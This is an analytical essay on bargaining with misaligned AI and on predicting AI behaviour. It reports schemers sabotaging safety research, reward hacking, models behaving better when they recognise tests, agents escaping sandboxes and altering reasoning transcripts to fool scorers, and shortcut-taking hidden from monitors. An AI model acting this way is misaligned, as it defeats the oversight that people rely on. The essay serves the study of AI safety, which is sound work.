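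The weak point of this calculation is the error rate, because a rate of one in a thousand among ordinary AIs means little when a very clever AI is searching for a case the test gets wrong. The test would also have to establish that the AI's intentions will survive as it grows and that they match what people want, which a builder of friendly AI would need to know too. Soares is therefore probably right about a bargain for a wonderful future after a takeover. His argument is much weaker when people ask for something they can judge without knowing how a superintelligence will think.

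### Can a young AI bind its successor?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might make a promise sincerely and keep it while it is weak. Its training may have taught it to talk like an honorable human, and that way of talking may guide much of its behavior. They expect this influence to fade as the AI becomes superintelligent, and they think of the later AI as a different person. Most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. Even if the AI learned to value promises for their own sake, they expect the mature version to satisfy that value in some strange way that doesn't benefit people.

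A young AI might try to build the promise into its successor's goals, but it would face the problem its own makers failed to solve, that of giving an AI the goals they intended. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses AIs that hope to shape their successors in secret. Such an AI would have to solve that problem covertly, with less feedback than its makers had, and perhaps before it had worked out what it wanted.

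So a young AI cannot bind its successor just by promising, and its other methods are poor. People who hope to be rewarded after a takeover therefore have little assurance that they will be. The young AI can't count on its successor to look after its interests either, which gives people something to offer it.

### Buying help that people can check

A schemer is an AI that hides goals its makers did not intend and strategically works against their control. Redwood Research imagines one called CoCo-Q, which by March 2028 has automated software engineering at a leading laboratory. It would like to seize power but knows it would probably fail, so it mostly does its job while quietly sabotaging some safety research. In December the laboratory deploys CoCo-R, a more capable schemer, which eventually takes over. CoCo-Q gets nothing unless CoCo-R happens to share its goals or chooses to reward it.

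Under the proposed deal, the laboratory would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented CoCo-Q's interests, since an AI cannot enforce a contract in court. In return, CoCo-Q would demonstrate how it had been deceiving people, report security flaws and stop its sabotage. The trustees would let it direct some of the money once people had partly confirmed its help. Most would stay in escrow until people had better tools for examining the records of what it had done. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* also proposes delaying payment until vastly more advanced AI arrives, when checking the earlier AIs' conduct should be extremely easy.

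The trade is possible because CoCo-Q and CoCo-R want different things, and CoCo-Q would rather get a small share from people than have CoCo-R take everything. Lukas Finnveden points out in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* that if all AIs formed a single bloc that valued every extra bit of resources equally, and humanity did the same, each side could gain only what the other lost. People have an advantage in bidding for CoCo-Q's help, because they can negotiate with it openly, while CoCo-R doesn't exist yet.

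Stastny and his colleagues mainly consider AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor. The share of resources people would have to offer rises steeply as that chance increases. Finnveden considers an offer of half of all future resources to a stronger AI. He gives people perhaps a 50% chance of following through, and supposes that the AI halves the value again because it distrusts its evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of all future resources to the AI, which might deter a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not one with a 20% chance. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much for so little.

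What people buy from an AI matters as much as the price. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts the possible purchases by how soon people can check them. Evidence of misalignment is usually the easiest to check. A laboratory could ask a retired AI to review its old work and point out where its copies had colluded to sabotage safety research, and people could then examine the sabotage themselves. They may need months or years to judge the quality of new alignment research. The essay puts the lowest value on a promise not to take over, because nearly every copy of the AI would have to keep it for a long time, and people might not notice that the AI was holding something back. The essay suggests buying a month of honest work and using it to train a replacement. The price would be higher because the AI would know that it was making itself obsolete.

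AI #1 asked people to keep their side of the deal before it kept its own. Under these proposals, people can check at least part of what the AI promised before they do their part, which shifts much of the risk from them to the AI.

### Why should the AI believe people?

An AI that helps first has good reason to worry that people won't pay. Its developers control much of what it sees and remembers, and they regularly test how it behaves in invented situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that no law forbids defrauding an AI. Even if people transfer money to a bank account for the AI, they can take it back before the AI spends it.

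However, the AI does not need to be certain that people will keep their promise. If it has a 1% chance of taking everything, a promise of 5% is worth more to it even if it thinks there is only a 25% chance that people will keep their word, since 0.25 × 5% is 1.25%. This assumes that it values resources in proportion to their amount. An AI that valued each additional galaxy less than the last would accept worse odds or a smaller share.

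People also have a motive to keep their word that AI #1 would lack as a superintelligence. They could save money by cheating an AI once it has given them its evidence, but they will want later AIs to believe their offers. Some also think that cheating an AI is simply wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares, who advise against deals that depend on a future superintelligence keeping its word, still say that people should keep their own promises to AIs. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000. Yudkowsky and Soares object to making that promise without intending to pay.

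Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025) proposes rules that would make such offers easier to believe. Companies would never stage fake deals, and would reserve a special string of text for messages they guaranteed to be true. They would also compensate AIs that had helped people against the AIs' own interests, especially if someone had deceived those AIs. Forethought's draft turns this into a company policy. Only designated administrators could use the markers of honesty, and the company would filter them out of everyone else's messages. It would also keep the weights of its deployed models so that it could compensate the models later.

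Finnveden holds past experiments to the same standard. In one, researchers did not follow through even when a model confessed to hidden goals. Ryan Greenblatt did better. He offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal to reveal that it objected to its training, and he kept his main commitments, although the original prompt had included false statements about how Anthropic trained its models.

These rules help only if an AI can tell that a company has adopted them. Developers can plant a fairly convincing false belief in a current model by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents. *A taxonomy of barriers* argues that an AI used for advanced AI research would know enough to judge which evidence is hard to fake. But such an AI would probably also know which parts of its own work people couldn't check, and therefore where it could cheat. Cheating is less of a problem when people buy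 a demonstration of past sabotage than when they buy a year of safety research.

The people negotiating may also lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. A company can give away its own money or computing time, but it can't commit future governments to handing over part of a galaxy. The same essay therefore favors deals that both sides can complete soon, with payments that are hard to take back.

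### AIs that want very little

Redwood Research's 2026 essay *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers AIs with unintended goals that take very few resources to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a grader to give it a high score on each task. Developers could simply give it that score, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. The essay compares this desire to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but leads many people to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

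The proposal sets the payment so that cooperation brings the AI nearly as much as it could get by taking over, say 99% as much. If the AI is 90% confident that developers will keep paying, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. If its confidence falls to 50%, the threshold falls to about 50% too.

The calculation fails if the AI also has expensive goals that it has kept hidden. Satisfying its cheap desires might make things worse by leaving it free to concentrate on the ambitious ones. It is also difficult to find out what an AI wants. In the essay's test, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice between a charity donation and a gamble on whatever cheap thing it wanted most, and it mostly denied having such preferences. The method also wouldn't work on a paperclip maximizer that always wants more paperclips, and the essay calls it "not an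 indefinitely scalable solution" because a vastly more powerful AI could be nearly certain of winning.

Finnveden roughly estimates how much an ambitious program of deals could reduce the risk of an AI takeover if a leading company promised 10% of its equity for payments to AIs. He gives the offer a 15% chance of winning over an AI that would not otherwise have cooperated, and halves this because other AIs might have cooperated anyway. He guesses that having some AIs on humanity's side would lower the risk by 17 percentage points in a world where AIs often hide unintended goals. He then multiplies by 20%, the chance of being in such a world, and by 55% because people might have discovered the problem without a deal. This gives a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points. He treats the figure as a starting point and thinks it is large enough to justify more work.

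A sudden jump in AI capabilities could reduce the benefit further. A laboratory might go from having an AI it could control without a deal to having one that would reject any deal the laboratory could offer, with little time in between. Finnveden doubts that bargaining would help much against an AI that was already likely to succeed in a takeover. No company could give an AI anything close to 80% of the future in exchange for giving up an 80% chance of controlling the world.

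## How well can people now predict or verify what an AI will do?

People who study AI can often predict what a model will do in familiar settings, and they have begun to find ways of identifying its motives, but they have little basis for predicting what a much more capable successor would do. They are in much the same position as a homeowner who has watched a builder finish forty roofs. She can be fairly confident about the next roof, but she can infer less from his record about his motives, and less still about how he would behave if he owned every building company in the country.

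### Behavior in familiar settings

Some behavior of current models is quite regular. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) measured how often AI agents earn a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as stealing the answer key. Three of the most capable openly available models did this in 50% to 96% of their runs on three common tests. The definition is broad, since it includes copying a remembered solution after being told to work one out, but people can still expect shortcuts when they give these models such tasks.

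Developers can know about a model's tendency without knowing what it will lead to. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported another, in a test where it had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the documents it publishes with its models, so it knew what kind of thing might go wrong, but not when it would happen or how far a model would go.

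### Models that recognize a test

Tests predict a model's behavior only to the extent that they resemble ordinary use, and a model that notices it is being tested can behave differently. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, and the rate rose to about 8%.

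The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the researchers only partly suppressed the recognition. It could also be lower, if tampering with the model's internals caused some bad behavior of its own. Either way, the original 0% was misleading. (Sonnet 4.5 did at least behave better when it suspected a test, which is how the simulation argument hopes a superintelligence would react.)

More recent work has looked at how often models suspect a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither finding shows how much this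 awareness changed the models' behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AIs can read it, which can give early warning of harmful actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their enclosed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running at the time.

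Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to reconstruct the events mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had tried to alter these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the official reports don't mention anyone examining the main model's internal activity during the incident, and that OpenAI's researchers could no longer query the model afterwards.

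Training can also make written reasoning less informative even when the model doesn't tamper with it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

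Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts.

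Suppose the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen. This was a small run and not part of any released model, but it gives developers a good reason not to punish what a model writes in its reasoning. Google says it avoids doing so.

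Even developers who follow this rule may be able to read less of a model's reasoning over time, because newer models need to write less of it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

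### Finding the motive

An honest answer could come from a model that values honesty or from one that expects a reward for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to tell such motives apart. During training, a grader scores a model's answers, and the training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards ("reward-seeking"). In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

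The two motives usually lead to the same action, so the researchers had to make them conflict. They trained the model on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that presented a claim about what its grader wants as fact. Telling the model directly is unreliable, because models may not accept claims in a prompt.

They prepared two copies of each model in this way. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and that some other authority prefers ordinary for-loops. For the second copy they implied the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

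grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the copy whose grader prefers them) − (rate in the copy whose grader prefers for-loops).

If the copies used comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, for example, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The comparison also controls for the possibility that reading so much about comprehensions made the model use them more, since both copies had read about them.

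The researchers applied this method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The checkpoints often followed the grader even when users or developers wanted the opposite. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When the researchers set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between those two stayed small, so the training had not just made the model more obedient to everyone.

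They then used the method to test honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needs it to complete its task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the early checkpoint, the two copies were about equally honest. At the late checkpoint, their honesty depended heavily on what they thought the grader rewarded. This makes an AI's record in tests weaker evidence that it will keep its promises, because a model like the late checkpoint may keep a promise only when it believes that someone is grading promise-keeping.

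The researchers tested the method on models for which they had some independent evidence of motives. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to take shortcuts, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which Redwood judged to have learned the habit less strongly, showed a much smaller change. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

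The results are limited evidence about motives. The researchers tested altered copies, so the findings apply to the original model only to the extent that the invented documents changed nothing except its beliefs about the authorities. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't establish how the released o3 behaves. The researchers also can't tell from this method whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. A model with the second motive might stop seeking approval once it no longer needed it.

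### Reading a model's internals

People might rely less on a model's behavior if they could read its intentions directly. Language models represent whatever they are processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. Goodfire compared the average activations in simple examples of code with and without cheating, and built detectors from the difference. These detectors caught shortcuts that AI monitors missed when reading the models' written reasoning. They also worked on data quite unlike the examples used to build them.

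Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn activations into ordinary text. One AI describes the activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which should favor informative descriptions. This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their most important findings by other methods. In a separate test, AI investigators with this tool were better than those without it at uncovering what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

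*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a way to read the concepts that a model is poised to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. The method does not read most of the automatic processing that underlies these concepts, which makes up a much larger share of what the model does.

Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic's production monitors now draw on them. They also help investigators work out what a model was thinking when it did something harmful. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of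 defense. They can currently give people grounds to investigate or stop a model, though finding no sign of a bad intention is much weaker evidence that the intention is good.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to researchers, and many concluded that neural networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata found that ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without any change to the model's size or training data. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron does would not automatically tell people what the whole model is planning, though it would make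 finding out much easier.

### Foreseeing a successor

Nobody can run these tests on a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasts about future models have to extrapolate from present ones. The o3 experiments show that this can fail even within a single training run. Someone who had tested only the early checkpoint would have concluded that its honesty hardly depended on the grader, which would have been a poor forecast of the late checkpoint.

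Developers still extrapolate from earlier models to later ones, and they have little choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's current models. It also acknowledges that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. The inference is reasonable from one model to the next, but it weakens over many steps. If each new generation had a 95% chance of resembling the last in the ways that matter, and these chances were independent, the chance of the resemblance lasting ten generations would be only about 60%.

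Both sides can therefore cite evidence from present models. Pessimists can point to one model that kept promises when it thought a grader rewarded doing so, and to another that behaved better when it recognized a test. They expect such behavior from an AI that is waiting until it is strong enough to do as it likes. But these models were responding to graders and tests, and neither result establishes that they had a long-term plan. A superintelligence might also be trained differently and have different motives.

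Optimists can reply that people can do things to an AI that no homeowner can do to a builder. They can copy the AI, use invented documents to change what it believes, read its internal activity and run it again. These methods work to some extent on present models. But a superintelligence might recognize that the documents are invented, or plan in a part of its mind that the tools for reading its activity don't cover.

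The figures from Google's training run illustrate how hard it is to draw conclusions about a bargain with a superintelligence from present models. By the end of the run, the model still mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts. Suppose that an AI planning to betray people would reveal the plan in its written reasoning equally often, and that people would release it only if they found no such plan. Planning betrayal would then cut its chance of release by 64%, which under the earlier release condition would give it a reason to hand over even half of everything. But the 64% figure would not apply to an AI that knew it could plan silently, so planning betrayal would not reduce its chance of release.

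## How much would a superintelligence give up by leaving humans alone?

A superintelligence would need only a very small reason to spare people if it lost very little by doing so. Estimates of the loss usually start with sunlight. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers a fraction (*r*/2*d*)² of the whole sky, where *r* is Earth's radius (about 6,370 kilometers) and *d* is its distance from the Sun (about 150 million kilometers). That is roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that share of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky uses the same fraction in his comparison with Bernard Arnault, who will not give a stranger $77 of his $170 billion.

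Yudkowsky uses the comparison against one claim, that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth's small part of the solar system because the solar system is so big. He adds that random generosity would not help. If Arnault spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and he would have far more than 2.2 billion things to choose from.

The analogy doesn't establish that an AI would lack a reason to spare Earth. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to". An AI might want humans to live, or somebody else might make it worth the AI's while. (Whether people could earn their sunlight through trade depends on how far comparative advantage applies.)

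The comparison also assumes that the AI wants all the energy it can get. If it wanted only a few gigawatts, it would give up nothing by sparing Earth. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious AIs, because they would see one that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel as a failed product. He gives the example of a security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 had to break into failed to start. o1 exploited a mistake in the test setup, started the program itself and made it print the secret it was meant to find. He adds that an AI with a hundred different goals would still enclose the Sun to capture its energy if just one of those goals always benefited from a little more.

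### The cost of delay

Sunlight is probably a small part of what the AI would give up. It doesn't lose any until its collectors nearly surround the Sun, and before that it has to build an enormous amount of industry. The fastest way to build it would probably make Earth uninhabitable. If the AI builds more slowly to keep people alive, it sets out for other galaxies later, and the expansion of the universe will have put some of them out of reach by then.

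Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach of something that leaves now at the speed of light. Each year of delay puts about three of them out of reach, or roughly one part in five billion of the reachable volume. That amounts to thousands of stars every second. By comparison, leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

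Matolcsi uses Ord's figure in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and adds a second cost. If alien civilizations are expanding towards Earth, they will take some of the space that the AI would have reached first. He argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise somebody would already have conquered Earth, and concludes that a year's delay costs at most about one part in 100 million. The same rates give these losses for other delays:

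| Delay | Lost to the expansion of the universe | Upper figure with rival civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion | 1 part in 37 billion |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 1.2 billion |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| Three years | 1 part in 1.7 billion | 1 part in 33 million |

Other estimates are similar. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. He expects that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt also thinks the delay would probably be under a month, and the loss well below a billionth of the AI's resources. Moving people into shelters would take fewer resources than preserving Earth.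 Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, though many people would regard that as death.

Christiano was replying to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, which lists two further reasons for an indifferent AI to kill people. The first is that living things are fuel. Soares recalls that burning the biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, which Christiano calls a rounding error. The second, more serious reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them forever. But an established superintelligence would need very few resources to watch them. One commenter points out that even several AI guards for every human would use little energy compared with what the humans themselves need to live.

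The AI might also have reasons to wait. Ord observes that a year's delay loses nothing overall if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or improves the chance of success by as much. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to spend time making sure it can control its own successors before it sends them to other galaxies. If the AI would have waited a year anyway, it might give up almost nothing extra by keeping people alive during that year.

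The first of two important exceptions is an impatient AI. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.4% of the total value by waiting a month, hundreds of millions of times more than the one part in 60 billion in the table. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also care less about taking over and be more willing to accept a deal from people.

The other exception is a race between AIs. Suppose two equally powerful AIs are both doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival is then twice as big. If they later divide the universe in proportion to their size, the first AI gets a third of it instead of half. It has lost a sixth of the universe by pausing, although the two AIs together have lost only one part in 60 billion. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would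 die after a takeover.

### How small a reason would be enough?

A patient AI with no rivals would need so little reason to spare people that an optimist doesn't have to show that punishment or reward is likely. If sparing people uses one part in 60 billion of the AI's resources, then a one-in-a-billion chance that it would later lose 2% of its resources for killing them is enough to make it spare them.

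However, tiny reasons can also count against sparing humans. The AI might see a one-in-a-billion chance that surviving humans would cause it trouble, or that somebody would offer more for Earth without them. At this scale, even a rough guess about strange possibilities can matter more than the month's delay. Giving up so little therefore helps humans only if the reasons for sparing them outweigh the reasons against.

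An AI might leave humans alone because it cares about them slightly. This can't support an argument from self-interest, which assumes an indifferent AI, but it has a large effect on forecasts of what an AI would do. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?* (2024) collects a debate between Christiano, Soares and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans collectively would spend more than a millionth. Humans are the only intelligent species we can compare AIs to, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would spend less than a trillionth. AIs learn by imitating people, and their training rewards them for seeming kind.

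According to Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness grew out of many accidents, such as the need to trade favors and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano replies that having many independent causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would probably have some causes of kindness of their own. But he accepts that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training kept penalizing kindness.

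Soares worries more about what form an AI's kindness would take. In *Niceness is unnatural* he argues that human niceness has many specific details, and that these would be different in a very different mind. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or turn them into creatures it liked better. Habryka doubts that concern for the particular beings alive now would survive long reflection, even in himself. Christiano thinks ordinary people trying to help a weaker species would notice and stop if that species considered their help as bad as murder. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep humans around but warp them.

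### A small preference or a small share?

Some critics object that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would fill the whole fruit bowl with peaches rather than give 1% of it to apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer having extra stars to having humans.

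A reader of Greenblatt's essay gives an example of an AI that cares slightly about humans. It loses one unit of value for every human it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. Killing eight billion people is therefore as bad for it as losing eight million stars, and the reader thinks this is enough for it to slow down and spare them. But at Ord's rate, and with 100 billion stars in a galaxy, the AI loses eight million stars in about 14 minutes, so it would kill people if sparing them delayed it by a month.

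In reply to the general objection, Greenblatt says he means a different kind of caring, one that makes an agent willing to give up a billionth of what it has, however much that is. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This fairly describes many people, but it would not describe an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter and valued each galaxy as much as the last. The smallness of the fraction would not matter to such an AI, because a billionth of 20 billion galaxies is still 20 galaxies.

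This objection doesn't affect strategic reasons in the same way. If sparing people would protect or gain the AI more stars than it would give up, even a single-minded paperclip maximizer would spare people, because the gain and the loss are both in stars.

### How many people would die in a takeover?

Greenblatt combines these considerations into a forecast. He supposes that AIs with unintended goals seize practically all power, and asks how many of the people then alive would die as a result. He counts drastic changes to someone's mind without informed consent as death, but not uploading that the person would accept on reflection. He considers three ways in which people might die:

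| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for power | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. Averaged over all cases, including extinction, the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

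The estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on a guess about whether the AI would have even a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that it would, either because it cared about them or because some other party, such as aliens, would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, caught in a race or never got around to keeping people alive. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive would get people through the expansion. The reader whose example used the 1,000-unit stars puts the chance of any such motive at no more than 10–15%. On that view, industrial expansion would kill nearly everyone in most takeovers, even though the two agree that the AI would give up little by sparing people.

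Greenblatt has since said that he relies more on outside reward than on kindness, perhaps 60 to 40. If the AI is indifferent to humans, only the argument from outside reward still applies.

People would have little protection during a takeover even if the AI had to give up very little to spare them afterward. Suppose that killing a billion people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 90% to 91%. That one percentage point is worth 1% of everything the AI hopes to control, which is ten million times the one-billionth share it might later give up to spare the survivors. Matolcsi, who thinks an AI would have good reason to spare people, says it would probably not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason but might well bomb the United States if that brought it closer to control.

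For this reason, a weaker AI could be deadlier than a stronger one. A superintelligence that was certain to win would gain nothing from a massacre, whereas a weaker AI might need one to win, or might kill millions in a failed attempt. Killing could also backfire by provoking resistance or driving away human allies. Greenblatt thinks the struggle could kill anywhere from almost nobody to a majority of people. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions.

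The researcher John Clark Levin thinks forecasts like Greenblatt's put too much weight on intermediate outcomes. He expects people to fight back once they see that an AI's industry is going to destroy their environment. They would then either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects human defenses to fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the death rate jumps. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weaker for a global conflict, because an AI could attack some countries and leave others alone.

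Levin gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence leaves no humans alive or only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That is the result if the first two groups are all takeovers, the third group includes none, and the second group loses half the population: (0.29 + 0.04)/0.37 is about 0.89. But an AI that seized power and then left people alone would belong in the third group. If a tenth of that group were takeovers of this kind, the average would fall to about 76%.

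## Would concern for its reputation make a superintelligence respect humans?

A patient superintelligence with no rivals would lose so little by sparing people that even a slight worry about its reputation might make it do so. But reputation restrains an agent only if somebody finds out what it did and can punish it. Three groups might be able to do both: humans, other AIs, and aliens the superintelligence meets later.

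### How repetition keeps players honest

If A betrays an opponent who never forgives in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A saves one year in prison now but serves one extra year in every later round. If *d* is the probability of another round, the extra years average *d*/(1 − *d*), so A does at least as well by staying silent when *d* is at least one half. If *d* instead measures A's patience, the next round must matter to A at least half as much as the current one.

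Retaliation doesn't have to be permanent to deter betrayal. Tit for Tat starts with silence and then copies the other player's last move. A player who betrays it once and then returns to silence serves one year in that round and four in the next, instead of two in each. The betrayal saves one year and then adds two, so the threshold is again one half.

Both calculations assume that every betrayal has consequences. Suppose instead that somebody notices and punishes a betrayal only with probability *m*, and that otherwise the game continues as if nothing had happened. With permanent revenge, silence now pays only if

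*m* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or equivalently *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *m*).

| Chance of punishment, *m* | Lowest *d* that keeps A silent | Average length of such a game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 101 rounds |
| 0 | none | no length is enough |

A small chance of punishment can deter a very patient player. At *d* = 0.999, about one in a thousand is enough. If the temptation were also smaller, so that betrayal saved A only a thousandth of a year, *m* could be a thousand times lower. But at *m* = 0, A has no reason to stay silent, however patient A is or however small the temptation. A also has no reason to stay silent if others would punish A whatever A did, because betrayal would then bring no extra punishment.

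### What observers have to see and believe

In a game with a known last round, players should have no reason to build a reputation. The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated this with a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of, say, 100 towns, one after another. If a competitor opens a shop, the chain can tolerate it or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it tolerates the shop. A price war in the 99th town would therefore deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

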